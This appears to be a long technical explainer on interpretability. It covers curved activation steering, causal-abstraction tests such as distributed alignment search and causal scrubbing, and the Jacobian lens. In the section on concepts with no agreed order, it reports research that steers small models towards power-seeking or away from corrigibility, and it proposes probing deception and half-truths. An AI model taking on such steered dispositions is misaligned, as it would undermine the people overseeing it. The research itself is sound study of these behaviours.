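Wurgaft and colleagues asked whether moving a model's activations along a curve changes its outputs in a natural way. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?". They recorded each question's last-token activation in layer 28, a late layer, and averaged the activations for questions with the same answer. They then reduced these averages to 64 dimensions with PCA and fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through them.

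They fitted a second curve to the outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. To measure the distance between two such lists $p$ and $q$, they used the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\bigl\|\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\bigr\|,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Taking square roots places every distribution on a sphere of radius 1. The outputs for weekdays form a loop because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to the right one.

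Wurgaft and colleagues then tested steering by moving activations from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. At each step they measured how far the output $p$ was from the nearest point $q$ on the output curve, using $-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, and combined the distances into a score they call energy. Lower energy means more natural outputs.

They also ran the test in reverse. They took a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and measured how closely those activations followed the activation curve. The table shows all three results.

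| Task | Correlation with output distances: along the curve / straight | Steering energy: along the curve / straight | Fit to the activation curve ($R^2$): reverse search / straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

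Steering along the curve moved the answer through the days in order. Steering along a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. This doesn't happen on the ideal circle, where Tuesday and Wednesday are still the most likely answers halfway along the straight line. So the real curve probably bends through more than two dimensions, which would also explain why the straight-line correlation for weekdays is 0.89 rather than 0.99.

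### How much the steering test shows

The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look, because for letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues drew both curves through the averages in the known order. Suppose the model represented no alphabetical order, and the average for each letter were equally far from every other. A curve drawn through the averages in alphabetical order would still have steps of equal length, so the distance along it between any two letters would be proportional to the number of steps between them. The same would hold for the outputs, so the correlation would be close to 1, even if the alphabet were shuffled. The results for weekdays and months are better evidence that the model represents an order, because that order came from the activations.

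The smooth transitions also come partly from how the curve is constructed. A curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model can be expected to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Only the points in between test the curve. A fairer comparison would be a path of straight segments through the same averages. Another test would be to fit the curve without Wednesday and check whether the model still answers "Wednesday" where Wednesday should fall on the curve.

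Another problem is that straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while curved steering replaced only its 64 main dimensions and kept the rest. Some of the average 2.8-fold difference in energy may come from information about the prompt that only the curved method preserved.

The reverse search avoids most of these problems because its only goal was to produce the right outputs. The paths it found still fit the activation curve much better than straight lines do, though the fit for ages was modest. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the output, at least in a late layer, where activations are already close to determining the next token.

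In one of two further experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a sequence of 2,048 words from a random walk over the grid. The model's activations formed a surface that matched the grid. Steering along either axis of the surface changed one coordinate (row or column) and hardly affected the other. The grid existed only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned its shape in training.

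The other experiment used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Straight-line steering gave blurred or misplaced cars, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. The video frames are more convincing than this correlation, because the researchers computed the "output" probabilities from the activations' distances to position averages, which made a close match likely from the start.

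### Beliefs about a list of numbers

The activations that represent a quantity can lie along a curve even when the quantity has a natural order. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation was fixed at 100, the activations formed a curve.

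The researchers then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 halfway towards 700. The predictions had a mean of 500, as intended, but were much too spread out. Moving along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100.

The task itself doesn't require a curve. The log probability of a number $x$ under a normal distribution is

$$\ln p(x) = \frac{\mu x}{\sigma^2} - \frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{a constant},$$

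which changes linearly with the mean $\mu$, apart from a constant that the softmax ignores. If the model's logits followed this formula exactly, averaging those for 300 and 700 would give the right distribution for 500. The failure of straight-line steering therefore reflects how this model approximates the distribution, perhaps because its probabilities for very unlikely numbers are inaccurate or because the final rescaling step changes the result.

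The steered outputs also aren't obviously unnatural. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So even without steering, the model passes through a state of high uncertainty as it moves from one belief to the other. Whether steering should follow that route or the curve of confident predictions depends on what the researcher wants the model to do.

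### A rival account of unreliable steering

Curvature isn't the only possible reason that steering often works on some prompts and fails on others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction but drops the one that independent concepts are perpendicular. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, as in superposition.

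On this account, the ideal steering vector for a given text is the difference between the text's activation and the activation of a fluent version that expresses the concept. Making a text angrier may also make it less formal, so the ideal vector can point in a different direction from the concept's. For example, suppose the ideal vector is (1, 0) and the concept's direction is (0.8, 0.6). The steering vectors (0.9, 0.44) and (0.9, −0.44) both have a cosine of 0.9 with the ideal vector, but their dot products with the concept's direction are 0.98 and 0.46, so the first has about twice the effect on the concept.

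Gao and colleagues argue that a researcher can estimate how far a steering vector deviates from the ideal. But they argue that the difference vector doesn't show whether the deviation will help or hurt, because many mixtures of concepts add up to the same difference. They report evidence for this across 100 concepts and several models. The theory applies to an idealised space in which each point corresponds to one output, but researchers usually steer in a middle layer with nonlinear layers after it.

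The two explanations can both be true. Curvature better explains the weekday results, because straight-line steering failed there in the same way on average across 16 prompts. Overlapping concepts better explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. If overlap is the main problem, following a curve won't make steering reliable.

### Concepts with no agreed order

Researchers can use the known order of weekdays, ages or character counts to draw the curve, but deception has no such order. With only two averages, one for honest answers and one for deceptive ones, infinitely many curves fit equally well, and a straight line is the simplest of them.

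*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies curved steering to concepts of this sort. The method adds products of the activation's coordinates as extra dimensions, moves along a straight line in the larger space, and approximately maps the result back, so the path in the original space is a curve. The paper compares this with straight-line steering in two small models. The first four rows of the table give the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the target answer to multiple-choice questions. The other four give the increase in another model's rating, out of 100, of freely written text.

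| Concept | Llama-3.2-1B: straight / curved | Phi-3.5-mini: straight / curved |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 / 47 | 2.9 / 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 / 28 | 2.3 / 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 / 24 | 0.6 / 25.4 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 21 / 17 | 2.1 / 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 / 19.5 | 85 / 100 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 / 26.1 | 61 / 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 / 28.2 | 85 / 75 |
| Excitement | 41.4 / 37.9 | 90 / 90 |

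Curved steering did better than straight-line steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but on free text it did better in only three of eight and worse in four. Raval and colleagues' claim that it consistently outperforms straight-line steering is therefore too strong. On Phi, straight-line steering barely affected the multiple-choice answers, which may mean the baseline was badly set up.

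Better steering wouldn't prove that these concepts are curved, because a more flexible method can steer better for other reasons. Raval and colleagues offer one such reason: the activations for corrigibility fall into clusters that need different steering directions, and their method adapts to each cluster. Separate clusters don't have to lie on a smooth curve.

They also tried to measure curvature directly, by training small networks to compress the activations and comparing two distances between points in the compressed space. One is the ordinary straight-line distance. The other is the length of the shortest path, measured by how much the decompressed activation changes along the way. They took ratios other than 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But if decompression stretches everything by a factor of 3, the ratio is 3 even for flat data. Only variation in the ratio would suggest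 curvature, and some of that could come from the compression network.

Results on ordered concepts are a weak guide to deception. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work, and note that these concepts affect whole passages, not just the next token. Deception may not form a single structure, since Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truth largely fail on sycophantic lies. A useful first experiment would collect honest answers, answers that omit something important, misleading half-truths and outright lies on the same topics. If degrees of deception lie along a curve, a curve fitted to the other answers should pass close to the activations for half-truths, and steering to that part of the curve should produce half-truths on new topics.

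## Testing whether a representation plays its claimed role

Steering along a line or a curve can show that a representation affects the output. Researchers usually claim more, for example that the representation holds a partial result which later layers use in a specific way. To test such a claim with causal abstraction, they write the explanation as a small algorithm and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They then replace a variable's value, and the activation of the matching part, with those from another input, and check whether both outputs change in the same way.

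### Swapping a partial sum

Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that correctly adds three numbers. Its hidden layer has three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then adds it to their sum. The hypothesis is that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers.

On the base input [1, 3, 5], the algorithm gets a partial sum of 4 and a total of 9. On the source input [4, 5, 6], it gets 9 and 15. Replacing the base's partial sum with the source's gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then copies L3's value from the source run into the base run. This is ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact output, 14.

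| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| the sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| the sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| the total | 15 |
| nothing that affects the output | 9 |

The choice of inputs also matters. With [4, 5, 5] as the source, the output would be 14 whether L3 held the first partial sum or the total.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

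$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{Net}(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = \text{Alg}(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\bigr],$$

where $b_i \leftarrow s_i$ means running base input $b_i$ with the variable's value from source input $s_i$. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a score of 1 for every variable means that all the swaps had the same effect in both. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) cautions that such agreement alone doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. That also requires an alignment, which assigns each variable its own separate block of the network.

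A high IIA can be easy to get. If the variable has the same value in both runs for half of the pairs, a swap that does nothing is correct on that half. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) therefore scores pairs that change the variable separately from pairs that leave it fixed.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable need not have a neuron to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network whose two inputs are each 0 or 1 and which should answer True only if both are 1. Its hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

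$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input in the algorithm gives (1, 1), so the output should be True. Copying $h_1$ from the source run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs False. If the researcher first rotates both activations back by 20 degrees, the coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and undoing the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network outputs True. The first test failed only because the researcher assumed that the variable lay in a single neuron.

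Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. If the columns of $W$ are $k$ perpendicular vectors of length one, the swap is

$$h' = h_b + WW^\top(h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. Training adjusts $W$ until the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's, and leaves the network's own weights alone. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as patching in a new coordinate system, with some dimensions set aside for activity that is irrelevant to the algorithm. The original version needed a manual search for the right $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this search with a learned mask over the dimensions.

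Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that first checks each pair separately. It also reached 100% on a language model that predicts whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The variable in that test was whether the first word implies the second.

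In the second case, Geiger and colleagues found that they could split the variable's subspace into representations of the two words. The model had stored the words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the test gave a perfect score to a variable that the subspace did not represent.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a related test called causal scrubbing in 2022. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as resampling activations in ways that should preserve the behaviour if the hypothesis is right. In the addition network, the hypothesis implies that L3 depends only on the sum of the first two numbers. Replacing L3's value in the run on [1, 3, 5] with its value from the run on [2, 2, 9] should therefore leave the output at 9, because both partial sums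 are 4. If L3 also carried the third number, the output would probably change.

DAS mainly checks whether changing a variable has the predicted effect, while causal scrubbing checks whether the details that the hypothesis ignores don't matter. Scrubbing needs no learned rotation, which leaves less room for overfitting. But a hypothesis can pass by ruling out very little. For example, a hypothesis that claims only that L3 depends on all three numbers separately allows swaps only between identical inputs, which can't change anything. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both methods as cases of one general theory, so they are better seen as complementary checks.

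### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function that turns activations into variables and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on this function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
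- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own place.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition almost certainly holds for a newly initialised transformer, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. None of the five conditions restricts how the network solves the task.

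The addition network shows roughly why the result holds. Each input has its own activation, so a flexible enough function can map the activation for [4, 5, 6] to a 9 in a coordinate labelled "partial sum". After the swap, the reverse function takes that 9 and the remaining information about [1, 3, 5], and returns an activation that makes the network output 14. The function itself has done the addition, and it could do the same for an algorithm that starts with the last two numbers, so a perfect score would no longer favour either explanation.

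Sutter and colleagues then showed that such functions can be learned. They repeated the object-pair experiment on a small network with three hidden layers. With a rotation, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the separate checks were no longer available there. A nonlinear function gave close to perfect IIA in every layer, so IIA no longer indicated where the checks were available. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible function scored over 80%.

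They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm had a single variable, recording whether the two names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. A nonlinear function reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer function was nearly perfect at every checkpoint from the start. A rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

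In practice, though, the functions couldn't match everything. An algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step stayed at about 50% with every kind of function. Sutter and colleagues think the functions they used were too small.

### Three replies

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. Curved concepts often fit this restriction. For example, a circle of weekdays lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use nonlinear representations. Allowing only linear maps therefore assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, and a good DAS score can't confirm that assumption.

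Another test is whether the map generalises. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the IIA on the test sentences was low. The nonlinear map had apparently learned facts about particular names, whereas a variable for the order of names should work with any names. The maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so ordinary held-out examples are not enough to reveal this problem.

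The remaining reply is to prefer simple maps. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and researchers never settled the same argument about probes. A control experiment avoids some of this difficulty by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map scores as well there, the score is weak evidence about what training produced. In the largest Pythia model, rotations pass this control but the eight-layer function fails it. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can do part of the task.

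Testing on new kinds of input seems the most useful of the three, because it doesn't require knowing in advance how the network stores information. It still isn't conclusive, because swaps can give misleading results even when the map is linear.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the network's output is $2h_2 + h_3$. In normal runs, $h_1$ and $h_3$ both equal the input, which is 1 or −1, and $h_2$ is always 0, so the output comes from $h_3$ alone.

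Now suppose the base is (−1, 0, −1), the source is (1, 0, 1), and we swap only the direction halfway between the first two coordinate axes, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation becomes (0, 1, −1) and the output is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as on the source. The swap scores perfectly, even though $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$ is always 0 in normal use. It works because the patch uses the difference in $h_1$ to change $h_2$ from 0 to 1. Swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would reveal the problem, because neither swap changes the output. Checking whether the patched $h_2$ has a value that occurs in normal use would also reveal it.

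In a reply, Wu, Geiger and others argued that an intervention isn't necessarily flawed if it uses directions that have no effect by themselves. Whether this matters depends on the claim. The direction in the example controls the output, so someone who only wants to steer the network could use it. But it is the wrong explanation of a normal run, because the output then depends on $h_3$.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the problem with no dormant direction. A model should write "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", because both subjects are singular. Suppose one direction records the subject's gender without affecting the output, with −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and another controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". The two sentences are then at (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Replacing the first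 sentence's value along the direction halfway between the gender and verb directions with the second sentence's value moves the first sentence to (0, 2), so the model writes "are".

A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number. Running the sentence about the woman would expose the error, because the verb is still "is". The error is harder to catch when the false explanation predicts the right answers on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found parasite features with linear maps in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. Their maps were slightly more flexible than rotations, but the example above needs only a rotation. Restricting the map therefore makes false matches harder to produce but does not rule them out.

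### Certified scores

A reported IIA is also an estimate from a limited number of swaps. Researchers often look at the results as they come in, stop when the score seems good enough, or concentrate on suspected failures, and a standard confidence interval doesn't account for any of this. In Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, the researcher first states which inputs and interventions the score is meant to cover. The method then gives an interval for the average score over that population. With 95% probability, the interval contains the true average at every point during the experiment, however often the researcher checks.

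If the researcher fixes the number of runs $n$ in advance and the scores lie between 0 and 1, a simple bound guarantees a margin of error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$ when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At 95% confidence, a margin of error of 0.05 requires 738 runs, and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445. If we test all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and report the best, we must lower $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.05/144, which multiplies the number of runs by about 2.3.

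The bound is looser than necessary when the scores hardly vary. Asiaee prefers a method based on betting. For each candidate value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the candidate is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researcher can reject any candidate against which the gambler reaches that amount. When the scores are consistent, this method rejects wrong candidates quickly.

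Asiaee tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits, comparing it with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each swap replaced about 10% of the neurons, the full and simplified networks agreed about 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 runs to certify agreement of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for a version of the simple bound that allows repeated checking. When the swaps replaced about half of the neurons, agreement fell to 69%. Whether the simplified network counts as faithful therefore depends on the interventions, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which ones were used.

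On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the logit difference, and 357 runs were enough to certify that recovery was at least 95%. Restoring three name-mover heads recovered 96.4%, and certifying the same 95% threshold took 840 runs. The saved values of these three heads already reflect computation by earlier heads, so the result doesn't mean that three heads do the task alone.

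Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate and can't establish that the metric captures the real mechanism. For instance, it could certify the 100% score that a nonlinear function gets on an untrained language model.

### A faster search

DAS also takes a lot of computing time, because researchers have to train a separate rotation for every plausible location. Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT, narrows down the locations first. It records how the algorithm's output changes when each variable changes, and how the network's output changes after a swap at each candidate location. It then pairs variables with locations that have similar effects, using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one collection of points into another with the least total movement.

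The largest test used Gemma-2-2B on multiple-choice questions about colours. The algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. The table gives the IIA for each variable, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 510 |
| PLOT, then DAS at the chosen layers | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 25 |
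| PLOT alone, using principal components | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 68 |
| Learned mask over principal components | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 15 |

Using PLOT to choose the layers for DAS cuts the time about twentyfold and lowers the score by two percentage points. PLOT alone is harder to recommend, since the learned mask scored about the same in less than a quarter of the time. In the run whose layers Chang and colleagues list, both versions of DAS located the position at layer 17 and the letter in a later layer, which matches the order in which the algorithm computes them.

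When a search takes less compute, it is easier to try many algorithms and locations until one fits. Chang and colleagues guard against this by using separate data to find, tune and test the match. They also say that a high IIA doesn't by itself prove that the network implements the algorithm.

### Comparing the explanations of two models

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work in the same way, without first describing how either works. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, so the explanation of how the model works should stay the same. They then measure whether a model's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other model's. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if the variant and the other model are equally likely to be closer,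 and 0 if the variant is always closer.

One test with known answers used transformers built to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six designs sort the list, and two count duplicates. Congruity was high between models of the same design, averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting designs.

Earlier studies had found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B.

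The evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from the test with known answers. Models in one family share their training data and general design, which could make their activations similar even if they solved the task differently. Making the variants also requires knowing which components matter, so any error in identifying the circuit affects the variants too. And two models can have a congruity of 1 while the accepted explanation is wrong for both.

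### What a reviewer should ask for

Before accepting that a representation plays a particular causal role, a reviewer should ask for:

- the algorithm, the location and the type of map, with base and source pairs on which rival algorithms predict different outputs;
- separate scores for swaps that should change the variable and swaps that shouldn't;
- a test on new names, wordings or values, with no further training of the map;
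- the score of the same type of map on an untrained network, and for an algorithm known to be false;
- the effect of each part of the swapped subspace by itself, and a check that the patched activations resemble normal ones;
- a confidence interval that allows for repeated checking and for every candidate tried, at more than one intervention strength;
- the swaps on which the network and the algorithm disagree, and how often they occur.

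## Reading concepts the model has not put into words

Probes, concept vectors and causal abstraction tests require the researcher to choose a concept first, but someone investigating a strange output may not know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't require that choice, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation directly into readable text. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words, and the natural language autoencoder produces a few short paragraphs.

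### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A simple way to look for it is the logit lens, which applies the model's last steps to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

$$\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr),$$

where norm is the final rescaling and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. This assumes that every layer stores information in the same directions as the last one, which is roughly true of late layers but not of early ones.

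The tuned lens first passes $h_\ell$ through a linear map. Researchers train this map for each layer so that the result predicts the model's final output. On the spider prompt, this training favours a map that makes the lens show "8" at a layer where the model has only computed "spider".

Gurnee, the first author of the study of line breaks in Haiku, and other colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the rate at which each coordinate of the final-layer vector changes as each coordinate of $h_\ell$ changes. The lens uses an average,

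$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

over a thousand prompts of ordinary text, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The reading of an activation is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

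Averaging the Jacobian over prompts separates an activation's general effect on what the model says from its effect in one context. Suppose strengthening a "spider" direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.3 in most contexts. In a question about legs it also raises "eight" by 0.9, and in a question about food it raises "flies" by 0.9. Using the Jacobian from the legs question alone, we would label the direction "eight". Few of the thousand prompts are about legs, so the average effect on "eight" is nearly zero, while the effect on "spider" stays near 0.3.

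The method may need fewer than a thousand prompts. Nanda reports that ten work almost as well and that even one gives respectable results, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. This is plausible because a single prompt of 128 tokens already contains about 8,000 pairs of positions to average over. Using fewer prompts saves a lot of computation, since each prompt takes as many backward passes as the residual stream has dimensions.

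Nanda also explains why derivatives work better here than a trained map. Suppose a later layer adds 3 to the logit of "eight" whenever the "spider" value is above 0.5, and this value is always 0 or 1. A regression from the value to the logit has a slope of 3, so it reads "eight" from an activation that represents only "spider". The derivative is zero at both 0 and 1, so the Jacobian leaves "eight" out.

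The J-lens differs from the logit lens mainly because it takes later positions into account. For example, "basketball" rarely comes directly after "Michael Jordan" but often appears later in the text. In Gurnee and colleagues' measurements, a version of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, though they thought it gave better readings in earlier layers.

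*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24. This is only one prompt, but it shows the kind of improvement to expect from the J-lens.

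### The J-space

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. There are more of them than the activation has dimensions, so researchers can usually write an activation as a sum of J-lens vectors in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time and no negative amounts:

$$h_J = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0.$$

The J-space is the set of all points of this form, with $k$ usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which a search algorithm finds approximately. The rest of the activation is its non-J-space component.

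Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace. For the three directions in the superposition example, which are 120 degrees apart, $k = 1$ gives three rays from the origin, while $k = 2$ covers the whole plane. The limit on $k$ therefore strongly affects what the J-space contains. To choose it, Gurnee and colleagues added vectors until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction did, which typically happened at around 25 vectors. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in their commentary that many of the corresponding words overlap in meaning. A later analysis found only one or two distinct ideas per layer.

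The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache call this a landmark in consciousness research, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

### Which part of a concept the model can report

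In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. To test whether this reading had any causal role, they swapped two concepts. If $V$ has the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" as its columns, and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, the steps are

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

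where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If $c$ is (3, 0.5), for example, the new activation has (0.5, 3), and everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model named rugby.

Other directions that represent rugby might work equally well, so this doesn't show that the J-space has a special role. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component with $k = 16$ and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

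They repeated the swap with each part, rescaling every change to the same size. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for the pure J-lens vectors.

Rescaling enlarged the J-space component roughly fourfold relative to the remainder, because a component with 6.5% of a vector's variance has about a quarter of its length. The test therefore shows that the J-space component affects the answer much more than the remainder does per unit of length, but it does not measure how much each part contributes at its normal size.

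The low figure for the remainder is also partly built into the method. The remainder is nearly perpendicular to the 16 vectors that best fit the concept. If the vector for the concept's own name is among them, moving along the remainder has almost no average first-order effect on that name's logit, because the lens defines each word's vector by that effect. The method doesn't guarantee a low figure, since the swaps are large and the prompts are new. But the result is better evidence that the lens works as designed than that the model has a separate system for reporting.

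The remainder's 5% could still have worked through the J-space if later layers detected the concept in the remainder and wrote it back in the J-lens directions. To check this, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values, at every position and layer. This control, called clamping, is similar to measuring a direct effect. It lowered the remainder's effect to zero.

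However, clamping every layer may block too much. In the last few layers, a token's J-lens coordinate nearly equals its logit, so holding it fixed there prevents the model from naming the concept in its answer, whatever route the information took. Clamping only the middle layers would be more informative.

### Unspoken steps in reasoning

Stronger evidence comes from tasks in which the swapped word is not the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" on the legs prompt, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Anthropic also reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency to those for China. *J-Space* reports that the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and that doubling its strength raised this to 101.

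Nanda considered a simpler explanation for such results but thinks it is unlikely for Claude. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, so swapping "France" would partly swap "Paris" too, even if the model did no two-step reasoning. In that case, swapping the answer directly should work about as well at the same layers. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, swapping the intermediate step worked much better.

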